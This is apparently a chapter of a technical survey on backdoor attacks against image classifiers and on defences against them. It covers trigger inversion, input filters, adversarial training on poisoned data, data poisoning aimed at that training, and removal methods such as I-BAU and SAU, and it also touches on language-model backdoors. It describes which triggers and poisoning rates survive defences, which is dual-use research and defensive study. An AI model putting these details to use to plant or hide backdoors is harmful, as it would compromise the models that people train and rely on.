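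People can also look at the recovered pattern, but it often resembles coloured noise. For a 2024 competition, one TrojAI team used an image generator to make its patterns recognisable. The organisers then asked 100 people to choose the real trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The share who chose correctly was 92% for a clownfish patch, 82% for a smiley, 17% for a strawberry and 5% for a wood-grain texture. A clear picture is not evidence of a planted trigger, because an image generator tends to produce a recognisable object from almost any input. For a jaguar-fur texture, the system's description was of a dog standing in the grass with a toy.

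Testing the pattern on independently trained models, as described earlier, gives better evidence than inspecting it.

### Testing inputs instead of models

A user who can't settle whether a model has a backdoor can still examine each picture before trusting the answer. Many detectors already did this for adversarial examples, and Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, tried four of them on triggered pictures:

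- Model mutation adds random noise to the weights of 100 copies of the model and counts how often the answer changes.
- The activation-space method predicts a label from the activations at each layer. A picture whose predicted label switches late in the network is suspicious.
- Kernel density measures how close the activations in the last hidden layer are to those of ordinary pictures with the same predicted label.
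- Local intrinsic dimensionality compares the distances to a picture's nearest neighbours, using several of the last layers.

Each cell of the table gives the AUC for adversarial examples first and for triggered pictures second.

| Model and trigger | Mutation | Activation space | Kernel density | Intrinsic dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, square | 0.98 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
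| Road signs, square | 0.94 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.99 |
| Faces, square | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.88 |
| Faces, watermark | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.76 |

Detectors designed for adversarial examples thus often did better on triggered pictures. The exception is the watermark, which covers the whole picture.

Mutation, which adds noise to the model's weights, detected triggered pictures only after Jin and colleagues reversed the test. A little noise changes the model's answer for many adversarial examples because they lie just across the decision boundary. Triggered pictures lie far from the boundary and keep their label even under enough noise to change the labels of clean pictures, so unusual stability is the warning sign. Two other detectors failed because they treat a change of answer as suspicious. One blurs the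 picture or reduces its colours, and the other takes a vote among noisy copies, but a white square used as a trigger survives the blur and the noise, so the answer stays the same.

The contrast partly reflects Jin and colleagues' choice of attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack makes minimal changes that tend to leave pictures close to the decision boundary, whereas PGD pushes them further into the wrong class, so its examples might look more like triggered ones. Jin and colleagues also chose the amount of noise and other settings by experiment for each dataset, which is harder for a defender who has never seen a triggered picture. Mutation took up to 0.44 seconds per picture, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for the model itself.

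A scanner can supply the triggered examples needed to build an input filter. Wang and colleagues used their recovered patterns to find the neurons that respond to the backdoor, then rejected any picture that activated them strongly. At a threshold that rejected 5% of clean pictures, this filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered pictures in the four models where the recovered pattern resembled the planted trigger. In the other two models, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%.

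The TrojAI evaluators tested a similar idea on 40 language models. They calculated the backdoor direction for each trigger, then measured how far a new input lay along it. The AUC at the best layer averaged 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to give the target text immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the text could come at any later point. A user who didn't have the real triggers would have to use whatever triggers a search had found.

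## Adversarial training on clean and on poisoned data

A defender who controls the training can try to produce a model that small changes don't fool, instead of searching a finished model for triggers. The most successful method is adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst perturbed version of each picture. In some experiments this also stops backdoors, as one might expect because a trigger is a change to the input too, but in others it makes the backdoor far more reliable.

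### The min–max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training pictures as they are. Mądry and colleagues minimise the average of the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

θ* = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σ max over allowed δ of L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ, θ)

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. The training loop alternates between them:

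1. Take a small batch of training pictures.
2. Run PGD against the current network on each picture, from a random start.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the perturbed pictures and their original labels.
4. Move the weights a small step in the opposite direction, then take the next batch.

The third step treats each perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights would also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because it shows that the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation. Real networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

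For a linear model with two classes, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The worst perturbation lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training is ordinary training with that amount subtracted from every score. Suppose ε = 0.03 and one input favours the correct class by 0.02 on average. A positive weight w on this input adds 0.02w to the score of an unaltered picture but lowers the score by 0.01w in the worst case, so training pushes w towards zero. An input that favours the correct class by 0.1 still adds 0.07w in the worst case and keeps its weight. Adversarial training therefore discards evidence weaker than ε and keeps stronger evidence, including any that an attacker has planted.

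### Cost and current results

Each PGD step needs its own gradient, so training with k steps takes about k + 1 times as long as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. Training with a single-step attack would be much faster, but when the perturbation budget was large, their networks learned to resist only the narrow range of perturbations that attack produces and did not resist PGD at all. Networks trained with later single-step methods can resist PGD for a while and then suddenly lose that robustness, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) links this collapse to a backdoor mechanism. The link is plausible, because a network could learn to treat the single-step perturbation as a cue, much as it learns a trigger.

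Robust classification also takes a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every picture, although ordinary training taught them to recognise digits. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made a residual network ten times wider. After adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and it classified 45.8% of pictures correctly under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

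*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, and the last column shows the average difference in clean accuracy from an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
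| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255, about 31 points higher than that of the network of Mądry and colleagues under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. In Bunzel's charts, the ImageNet models have robust accuracies between 26% and 64% at half the perturbation limit. The losses in the last column are rough because about half of the comparisons use a related architecture rather than the same one. For ImageNet, where every architecture matched, the loss was still 8.5 points.

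### Three premises

The argument that adversarial training stops backdoors assumes that the network classifies every picture within ε of x correctly and that the trigger changes x by no more than ε. The triggered picture T(x) is then one of those pictures, so the network classifies it correctly and the backdoor fails. This requires a trigger within the perturbation budget, correct training labels, and training that succeeds on new pictures as well as those in the training set.

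The most common trigger, a bright 3 × 3 patch, violates the first premise because it changes pixel values by far more than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. A network can therefore resist every perturbation it was trained on and still respond to the patch.

Dirty-label poisoning violates the second. Suppose the attacker puts a patch on a picture of a lorry and labels it "frog". Adversarial training then teaches the network to classify every picture within ε of the patched one as "frog" and every picture within ε of the clean one as "lorry". These labels conflict only if the two regions overlap, which requires the patched and clean pictures to be at most 2ε apart. A bright patch puts them much further apart, so the network can learn both labels, and small perturbations of a triggered picture no longer disturb the backdoor.

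As for the third premise, even the best CIFAR-10 model fails on about a quarter of the test pictures. A trigger within the budget can succeed only on pictures for which the network isn't robust, but that is about half of them when robust accuracy is 50%. Longer training can also lower robust accuracy on test pictures, an effect called robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 whose robust test accuracy jumped after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, and then declined as training went on.

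### When adversarial training helps the attacker

Weng, Lee and Wu ran the first large test of adversarial training on poisoned data in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020). They added a small patch to the corner of images from the target class without changing the labels. The patch was 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. They poisoned 5% of the training examples, which on CIFAR-10 is half of the target class, and trained one network normally and one adversarially on the same data.

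| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The increase persisted with weaker attacks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the success rate of a single-pixel trigger from 31.1% to 69.8%. With the original patch on only 1% of the training examples, the success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%.

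Certified training had the same effect. Weng and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which computes limits on a network's outputs for all perturbations within the budget and trains the network to classify correctly anywhere within those limits. On MNIST, the attack success rate rose from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the data poisoned, it rose from 81.8% to 100%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.7% to 50.8%. The certificate doesn't cover the patch, because the patch exceeds the budget.

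Weng and colleagues call this a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness, but two of their results don't fit that description well. Denoising layers, which smooth a network's internal activations, raised the success rate of backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 99.6% without any gain in accuracy on PGD adversarial examples. On MNIST, adding the same layers to adversarial training cut the backdoor success rate from 67.2% to 20.8%, while accuracy on PGD examples dropped by less than three points.

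To explain the effect, they drew saliency maps, which show the gradient of a model's prediction with respect to each pixel. The maps of the adversarially trained ImageNet network followed visible shapes more closely. They infer that such a network relies on robust features, and that a patch which always accompanies one label is an especially convenient robust feature. A few maps are weak evidence for this. One trigger, which only removes the blue from a small region, also seems to be an exception, since they describe it as non-robust and its success rate on CIFAR-10 still rose from 33.5% to 72.4%. But removing the blue can change a pixel value by far more than 8/255, so the trigger may well be robust in the sense that matters for training, even if people hardly notice it.

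The clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues suggests a more concrete explanation. Their attack made the usual features of the poisoned pictures unreliable, and adversarial training does something similar to every picture at every step. PGD weakens the evidence from features such as wings and beaks but can hardly dim a bright patch, so the patch becomes the most reliable sign of the target class. The attacker therefore gets the benefit of Turner's perturbations without having to compute them.

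Adversarial training also affected other defences, in opposite directions. Weng and colleagues tried two filters that look for poisoned training pictures by their unusual activations. They measured the share of removed pictures that were actually poisoned:

| Filter, on CIFAR-10 | Poisoned | Dirty labels, ordinary training | Clean labels, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 5% | 81.6% | 50.1% |
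| Spectral signatures | 1% | 24.4% | 10.6% |
| Activation clustering | 5% | 100% | 48.2% |
| Activation clustering | 1% | 100% | 9.6% |

With clean labels, the poisoned pictures make up half of the target class at the higher rate and a tenth at the lower one, so the figures in the last column are about what random removal would achieve. However, the two columns differ in the labels as well as the training. Wrongly labelled pictures probably stand out more under any kind of training, so we can't tell how much of the decline comes from adversarial training.

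Trigger unlearning was more effective on adversarially trained models. The defender reconstructs the trigger, as in Neural Cleanse, and then trains the model further on randomly labelled images that contain it. For a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after unlearning was 39.3% in the ordinary model and 1.2% in the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the rates were 39.8% and 4.0%. This comparison has the same flaw, but an effect is plausible. A robust network has fewer fragile patterns for a gradient search to exploit, so the search is more likely to find the trigger.

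### The budget and the type of perturbation

In their main experiments, Weng and colleagues used an ℓ∞ norm and one budget per dataset. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied both in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 data with four types of perturbation: ℓ∞, ℓ2, spatial and perceptual. A spatial perturbation moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, and a perceptual one is limited by how much it changes a network's internal activations.

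With ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, they first saw the same effect as Weng and colleagues. The success rate of a clean-label 3 × 3 patch rose with the budget and reached 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 it dropped to nearly zero, but clean accuracy also fell, from about 80% to about 70%. The first premise can't explain the drop in the patch's success, because the patch still far exceeds a budget of 16/255, or about 0.06.

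One possible reason is that responding to the trigger makes the network easier to attack on clean pictures. In the linear model, suppose the trigger raises one input from 0 to 1, and the network puts a positive weight u on that input in favour of the target class. This adds (1 − ε)u to the worst-case score of each poisoned picture. But PGD can also push the same input by ε in every clean picture, which lowers that picture's worst-case score by εu. The patch was on only 0.5% of the training pictures, so there were 199 clean pictures for each poisoned one, and the total reduction rises quickly with ε.

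Spatial training reduced the patch's success rate much more, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. Without a defence, the patch had a success rate of 100% and the network a clean accuracy of 94.82%. Spatial training with a small budget cut the success rate to 3.03%, with a clean accuracy of 84.21%. Gao and colleagues suggest that small displacements easily distort the patch. They also tested random displacements, which would avoid the computation needed for the attack, but these left the success rate at 44.98% at a similar clean accuracy of 83.68%.

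The ranking was reversed for a blended Hello Kitty picture. Spatial training left the attack's success rate at about 80%, whereas ℓ∞ training with a budget of 4/255 reduced it from 98.47% to 4.56%, with a clean accuracy of 87.17%. Even a faint blend with α = 0.1 can change a pixel value by up to 25/255, so adversarial training can apparently defeat a trigger that lies partly outside the budget. PGD can imitate or weaken much of the blended pattern by shifting every pixel towards or away from it, but it can't do this with a bright patch. The WaNet warp was the easiest trigger to stop, and ℓ∞, spatial and perceptual perturbations all worked against it.

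A defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255 with small spatial ones in adversarial training. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, and no backdoor exceeded 6%. Average clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate was 5.46%, but a random blended pattern still worked on 22.88% of pictures. Clean accuracy there fell from 75.89% to 56.18%. Neural attention distillation, a repair method, preserved more accuracy on CIFAR-10 (88.20%, with an average success rate of 7.77%), but unlike the combined training, it needs some trusted clean data.

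They also tried an attack adapted to adversarial training, which optimises faint changes to the training pictures so that a network adversarially trained on them will respond to a trigger. Its success rate never exceeded 3% against ℓ∞ training at 8/255. This is weak evidence of security, because the attack reached only 48.68% even against ordinary training. A plain patch had also succeeded against ℓ∞ training, both in their experiments and in Weng's. They did not test the adapted attack against the combined training. A large patch of uniform colour would be a more obvious candidate for that test, since small displacements barely alter its interior and small changes in brightness barely dim it. The patches they tested were small, and most had fine patterns such as a checkerboard.

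### A trigger inside the budget

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) studied the case where the first premise holds. Their theory starts from what they call memorisation capacity, the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still classifying normal data correctly. For the dirty-label attacks in their framework, a backdoor is possible exactly when the model can memorise at least one set of triggered inputs in this way. For example, if the data fill only 50 of a linear model's 100 dimensions, the attacker can use the other 50.

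Adversarial training can provably expose a backdoor attack if the trigger is one of the changes used in training. A robust network must classify triggered pictures by what they show, whereas the poisoned labels require the target class. With enough clean and poisoned data, no network can do both, so the loss under attack stays high and the defender can reject the data. If that loss is low, the network must be robust to the trigger. The proof assumes that training finds the true minimum of the min–max objective, which nobody can guarantee for deep networks.

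To see whether the idea works in practice, Manoj and Blum trained small networks on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. Their trigger was an X in the top left corner that changed no pixel value by more than 0.3, and they labelled every poisoned picture as the target digit. These are the results for the target digit 0:

| Share of training data poisoned | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
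| Attack success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Training error, adversarial training | 2% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Training error under PGD, adversarial training | 9% | 13% | 24% | 27% | 41% |

For all ten target digits, the attack success rate after adversarial training was between 0% and 6%. The error on the training data (third row) rose by almost exactly the share of poisoned pictures, so the networks had mostly ignored the false labels, which may explain the low success rates.

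A defender could also use the high error to detect poisoning, as the theorem suggests, but only in large attacks. With 5% poisoning, the error under PGD was four points above its usual level, and Manoj and Blum estimated it from a sample, with a margin of error of about two points. A defender would not notice an attack like that of Chen and colleagues, which used 57 pictures among 600,000. A small rise would be still harder to interpret on CIFAR-10, where the error under PGD is high even for clean data.

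Weng and colleagues used the same dataset and the same budget and got the opposite result:

| MNIST experiment | Weng and colleagues | Manoj and Blum |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3 × 3 patch, not limited by the budget | X, at most 0.3 per pixel value |
| Labels of poisoned pictures | Correct | Changed to the target |
| Attack success, ordinary training | 17.2% | 100% |
| Attack success, adversarial training | 67.2% | 0% to 6% |

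The size of the trigger is the most likely cause. PGD could add or erase the whole X during training, which made the X useless for predicting the label, but it could only partly imitate the patch. The labels are unlikely to explain the difference, because changing them normally makes an attack stronger. Gao and colleagues also found that ℓ∞ training failed against a patch with changed labels, so changed labels alone don't make a backdoor easy to resist.

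### Poisoning aimed at adversarial training

An attacker can also target the third premise and stop adversarial training from making a network robust. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, did this without adding a trigger or changing any labels. They altered every training picture by at most 8/255 to *lower* the loss on its correct label, which strengthens the fragile features that adversarial training is supposed to discard.

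In the earlier linear example with ε = 0.03, adversarial training discards an input that favours the correct class by only 0.02. If the attacker shifts that input by another 0.03 in every training picture, it seems to favour the correct class by 0.05, which exceeds ε, so the network keeps it. In clean test pictures the input still favours the correct class by only 0.02, so a perturbation of 0.03 makes it favour the wrong class. If the attacker instead pushes the input towards the wrong class, the attack backfires, because adversarial training then discards the input.

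The results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 fit this account:

| Training data | Budget used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Altered | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Altered | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

Clean accuracy rose, so a trainer who watches only clean accuracy would think the data had improved. The attack also transferred to five other architectures, and it lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 24.30% to 18.74%.

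The remedy in the last row is to train with a larger budget. Tao and colleagues prove that a budget of 2ε is always enough if training succeeds. A test perturbation moves a picture at most ε from the original, and the attacker has moved the training version at most ε from the original, so the two are at most 2ε apart. In the linear example, a budget of 0.05 would be enough. The larger budget lowers clean accuracy, and the trainer has to find a suitable value by trial and error.

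The attack must alter a large share of the training data to work. When Tao and colleagues left 80% of the training pictures unaltered, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 50.56%, almost the same as the 50.63% for clean data. The attack is therefore a realistic threat from someone who supplies a whole dataset, but hardly from someone who slips in a few pictures. EntF, another clean-label attack on adversarial training, mixes the features of different classes so that the network learns little from the pictures, according to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025).

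### A faint trigger that survives

In 2025, a backdoor called Grond appeared to survive adversarial training even though its trigger is faint. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, use a universal perturbation of at most 8/255 as the trigger, computed on a separate network to push pictures towards the target class. They add it to pictures of that class and leave the labels correct. During training, they also repeatedly reset the weights that respond most strongly, so that the backdoor spreads over many neurons. These are the CIFAR-10 results after adversarial training:

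| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.56% | 62.24% | 89.69% |
| VGG16 | 85.64% | 59.75% | 85.78% |
| DenseNet121 | 86.67% | 58.66% | 64.30% |

The last two columns can't both describe the same perturbation budget unless PGD missed many adversarial examples. If a trigger within 8/255 sends 89.69% of pictures from the other nine classes to the target class, the ResNet-18 can be robust on at most 10.31% of those pictures. Even if it were robust on every picture of the target class, its robust accuracy at 8/255 would be at most about 19%, but the reported figure is 62.24%.

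Either the PGD test used a smaller budget than the trigger, or PGD failed to find a perturbation that the attacker already had. The first explanation seems more likely. The ResNet-18 that Tao and colleagues trained on clean data at 8/255 had 82.17% clean accuracy and 50.63% accuracy under PGD. Both figures are well below those for Grond, and a smaller budget would raise both. If so, Grond is another trigger outside the budget. Including the known trigger among the attacks when measuring robust accuracy would be a useful check in any such experiment, because an image should not count as robust if the trigger can change its classification.

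## Removing a backdoor with adversarial examples

A defender who receives a trained model cannot filter its training data, but can still try to repair the model. The defender has the backdoored network's weights and a small set of correctly labelled pictures, usually 5% the size of the training set (2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10). These are far too few to train an accurate network from scratch, and none carries the trigger. The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class.

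A linear classifier shows why adversarial examples might help remove a backdoor. Suppose the target class c has a large weight on one input, which is 0 in every clean picture and 1 when the trigger is present. For a picture of another class, the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight is p_c times the value of the input, where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. On clean pictures this gradient is zero, so more training on them doesn't change the weight. If an attack raises the input to ε, the gradient becomes p_c · ε, and each training step on the attacked picture lowers the weight.

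Poisoned pictures in the training data keep pushing the weight back up, but nothing does so when a defender repairs the network with clean data. Adversarial training may therefore help the defender, even though it helped the attacker in the experiments of Weng and colleagues.

### Backdoor risk is at most adversarial risk

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, state the connection as an inequality. Let S be the set of perturbations that the defender considers, such as all those with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε. Among clean pictures that do not belong to class c, let

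R_bd = share of pictures with f(T(x)) = c

R_adv = share of pictures for which some δ in S gives f(x + δ) ≠ y

If the change made by the trigger, T(x) − x, always lies in S, then R_bd ≤ R_adv. The proof takes two lines:

1. If f(T(x)) = c, then δ = T(x) − x lies in S and gives the wrong answer c, so x also counts towards R_adv.
2. Every picture that counts towards R_bd therefore counts towards R_adv, and both are shares of the same set of pictures.

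A defender who reduces R_adv to 2% thus limits every trigger in S to a success rate of at most 2%, without knowing any of them. But the bound is very loose. For an untampered network at a budget of 8/255, R_adv is close to 100%, while an arbitrary trigger hardly ever works. This is because R_adv allows a different perturbation for each image and counts any wrong answer, whereas an attacker has to choose the trigger and the target in advance. Lowering R_adv therefore mostly means fixing weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor, and it reduces clean accuracy.

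The premise also fails for some common triggers because they exceed the perturbation budget. Wei and colleagues consider the premise mild and use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, or 51/255, in their experiments. A blended image with α = 0.2 fits within that budget, but a white patch on a dark background does not. The inequality gives no guarantee for such a patch, so only experiments can show whether the repair works.

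### Fine-tuning on adversarial examples

The simplest method comes from Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. With θ′ for the weights of the backdoored model, it has three steps:

1. For each clean picture xᵢ, run an untargeted attack on the backdoored model to find the δᵢ within the budget that maximises L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ, θ′).
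2. Starting from θ′, fine-tune the model to minimise the average of L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ, θ), using the correct labels.
3. Fine-tune again on the unaltered pictures to recover clean accuracy.

Unlike adversarial training, the method computes the perturbations once, against the original backdoored model. Mu and colleagues reason that these perturbations resemble the trigger, so the second step is nearly the same as training the model on pictures that contain the trigger but have their correct labels.

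The table compares attack success rates after ordinary fine-tuning on the clean pictures and after adversarial fine-tuning. Before repair, every rate was at least 98.9%.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary | Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 6.53% | 1.09% | 99.26% | 1.65% |
| Blended image | 11.31% | 0.93% | 1.02% | 1.19% |
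| Sinusoidal stripes | 4.14% | 1.39% | 42.13% | 4.12% |
| WaNet warp | 12.80% | 0.46% | 77.45% | 5.32% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial fine-tuning reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.7 points. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the BadNets model's accuracy from 94.67% to 85.82%, a large drop for training on correct labels, which suggests poorly chosen settings. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened several backdoors, which it would not have done in the linear example. A deep network uses the same weights for many purposes, so training on clean pictures can also disturb its response to the trigger.

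The linear example also suggests that the method should fail when the model gives the target class little probability on the perturbed pictures, because each step lowers the trigger's weight in proportion to p_c. Mu and colleagues found that untargeted attacks favour that class, but later experiments on other models did not always confirm this. A model without that bias would be a good test of the repair. Mu and colleagues also chose the attack settings separately for each backdoor, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

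A second version of the method works without trusted pictures if the defender has the poisoned training set. The defender repairs the model with a random sample of the training pictures, then compares the original and repaired models' scores on every training picture. Poisoned pictures should show the largest differences, so the pictures with the smallest differences form the sample for the next round. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the blended trigger's success rate to 1.16%, but the BadNets patch still worked on 11.30% of pictures. Mu and colleagues explain that a few patched pictures left in the sample are enough to preserve that backdoor.

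### Unlearning a universal perturbation

If a single pattern triggers the backdoor in every picture, the defender can search for a single perturbation. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, use the objective

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ), where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σ L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ, θ)

Here δ has no index i, so all pictures share it. For a trigger that adds a fixed pattern, the highest error rate that one shared perturbation can cause lies between R_bd and R_adv, so it bounds R_bd more tightly than R_adv does. Trigger inversion followed by unlearning, as in Neural Cleanse, is a special case that solves the inner and outer problems separately. Zeng and colleagues raise the loss on the correct label instead of lowering it on a suspected target, so they don't need a separate search for each class.

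The obvious algorithm alternates between finding a universal perturbation and training on it. In 20 runs, the attack success rate fell erratically and varied widely from run to run. One reason is that the usual algorithm for universal perturbations adds up changes made for individual pictures, and these can cancel each other out. Another is that treating the perturbation δ as fixed during the training step is justified only if δ is the true maximum.

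If the search stops early, the best δ for the new weights may differ from the current one in a way that matters. Write δ(θ) for the perturbation that the search finds. The full gradient of H(δ(θ), θ) is

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ

At an exact maximum inside the budget, ∂H/∂δ is zero, so the second term disappears. Otherwise it corrects the first term. For example, H = θδ − δ²/2 has its maximum at δ = θ. The maximum value is θ²/2, so the true gradient at θ = 1 is 1. If the search stops at δ = 0.5, the first term is only 0.5. Here dδ/dθ = 1 and ∂H/∂δ = θ − δ = 0.5, so the second term adds the missing 0.5.

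For a network, the implicit function theorem gives

dδ/dθ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ ∂²H/∂δ∂θ

Inverting this matrix would take far too much computation, so the algorithm, called I-BAU, approximates the product with a few rounds of an iterative solver. The formula strictly holds only where ∂H/∂δ is zero, and the correction is not needed there. Zeng and colleagues use the formula at other points as an approximation, arguing that similar second-order methods tolerate such errors well.

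The I-BAU paper reports that, in tests on eleven attacks and two datasets, the defence usually matched or beat the best of six others. I-BAU was more than 13 times as fast as the fastest of the six when the backdoor had one target class, and it still worked with 100 clean pictures.

### Unlearning only the shared mistakes

Wei and colleagues tighten the bound differently. They keep the old backdoored model for comparison and sort the adversarial examples of the model under repair by how the old one classifies them:

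| Type | Answer of the model under repair | Answer of the old model |
|---|---|---|
| I, shared | Wrong | The same wrong class |
| II | Wrong | Correct |
| III | Wrong | A different wrong class |

Suppose the trigger made the old model assign a picture to class c. If the trigger still works on that picture in the repaired model, the repaired model also assigns it to c, so the triggered picture is a shared adversarial example. The defender can therefore ignore Types II and III for every picture on which the trigger originally worked.

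Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) looks for a perturbation δᵢ that raises the loss of both models while keeping their outputs similar. It then trains the new model to minimise a weighted sum of its ordinary loss on the clean picture and the penalty

−log(1 − p_w(xᵢ + δᵢ, θ))

where w is the old model's answer to the perturbed picture. The penalty applies only if w is wrong. Suppose the old model classifies a perturbed cat as "frog". If the new model gives "frog" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 2.3, and at 0.1 it is about 0.1. The penalty doesn't require the rest of the probability to go to "cat".

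Wei and colleagues replaced each half of the method with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training to see which part matters. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate on Tiny-ImageNet. Before repair, clean accuracy was about 56% and each of the three triggers worked on more than 98% of pictures.

| Search for | Train the model to | BadNets patch | Blended image | Low-frequency pattern |
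|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared examples | Disagree with the old model | 50.60% / 0.27% | 51.47% / 0.02% | 51.31% / 0.72% |
| Shared examples | Give the correct label | 37.21% / 0.30% | 38.35% / 1.77% | 36.68% / 0.17% |
| Any adversarial examples | Disagree with the old model | 53.05% / 28.57% | 53.16% / 69.22% | 52.57% / 68.65% |
| Any adversarial examples | Give the correct label | 46.66% / 2.48% | 46.39% / 38.03% | 46.69% / 13.68% |

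Searching for shared examples removes most of the backdoor, and its weaker training requirement preserves clean accuracy. The last row shows ordinary adversarial training on clean data, which reduced the patch attack's success rate to 2.48% even though the patch exceeds the perturbation budget. This is consistent with the linear example, in which no poisoned pictures remain to restore the trigger's weight.

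Wei and colleagues compared attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after several repairs, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The table includes two methods that don't perturb the input. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes suspicious neurons, and neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the model to imitate a teacher network's internal activations.

| Trigger | No repair | ANP | NAD | I-BAU | SAU | Triggered pictures classified correctly after SAU |
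|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 95.03% | 4.88% | 2.14% | 1.21% | 1.53% | 88.81% |
| Blended image | 99.92% | 84.88% | 97.69% | 13.99% | 6.14% | 64.89% |
| Input-specific | 98.26% | 1.32% | 1.68% | 63.36% | 1.27% | 88.54% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 99.28% | 39.99% | 47.83% | 21.83% | 4.18% | 81.54% |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 98.27% | 36.42% | 10.66% | 1.28% | 1.67% | 57.96% |

I-BAU does worst on the input-specific trigger, as expected, because it looks for one perturbation for all pictures. This doesn't explain its failure on Tiny-ImageNet, where a plain BadNets patch still worked on 98.31% of pictures. Poorly suited settings are a more likely cause.

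The last column of the table shows a drawback of SAU's weaker requirement. After SAU, the model assigned only 6.14% of pictures with the blended trigger to the target class, but it assigned about 29% to some other wrong class. An attacker who only wants a car to miss a stop sign may therefore still succeed, even if the model no longer classifies the sign as a speed-limit sign.

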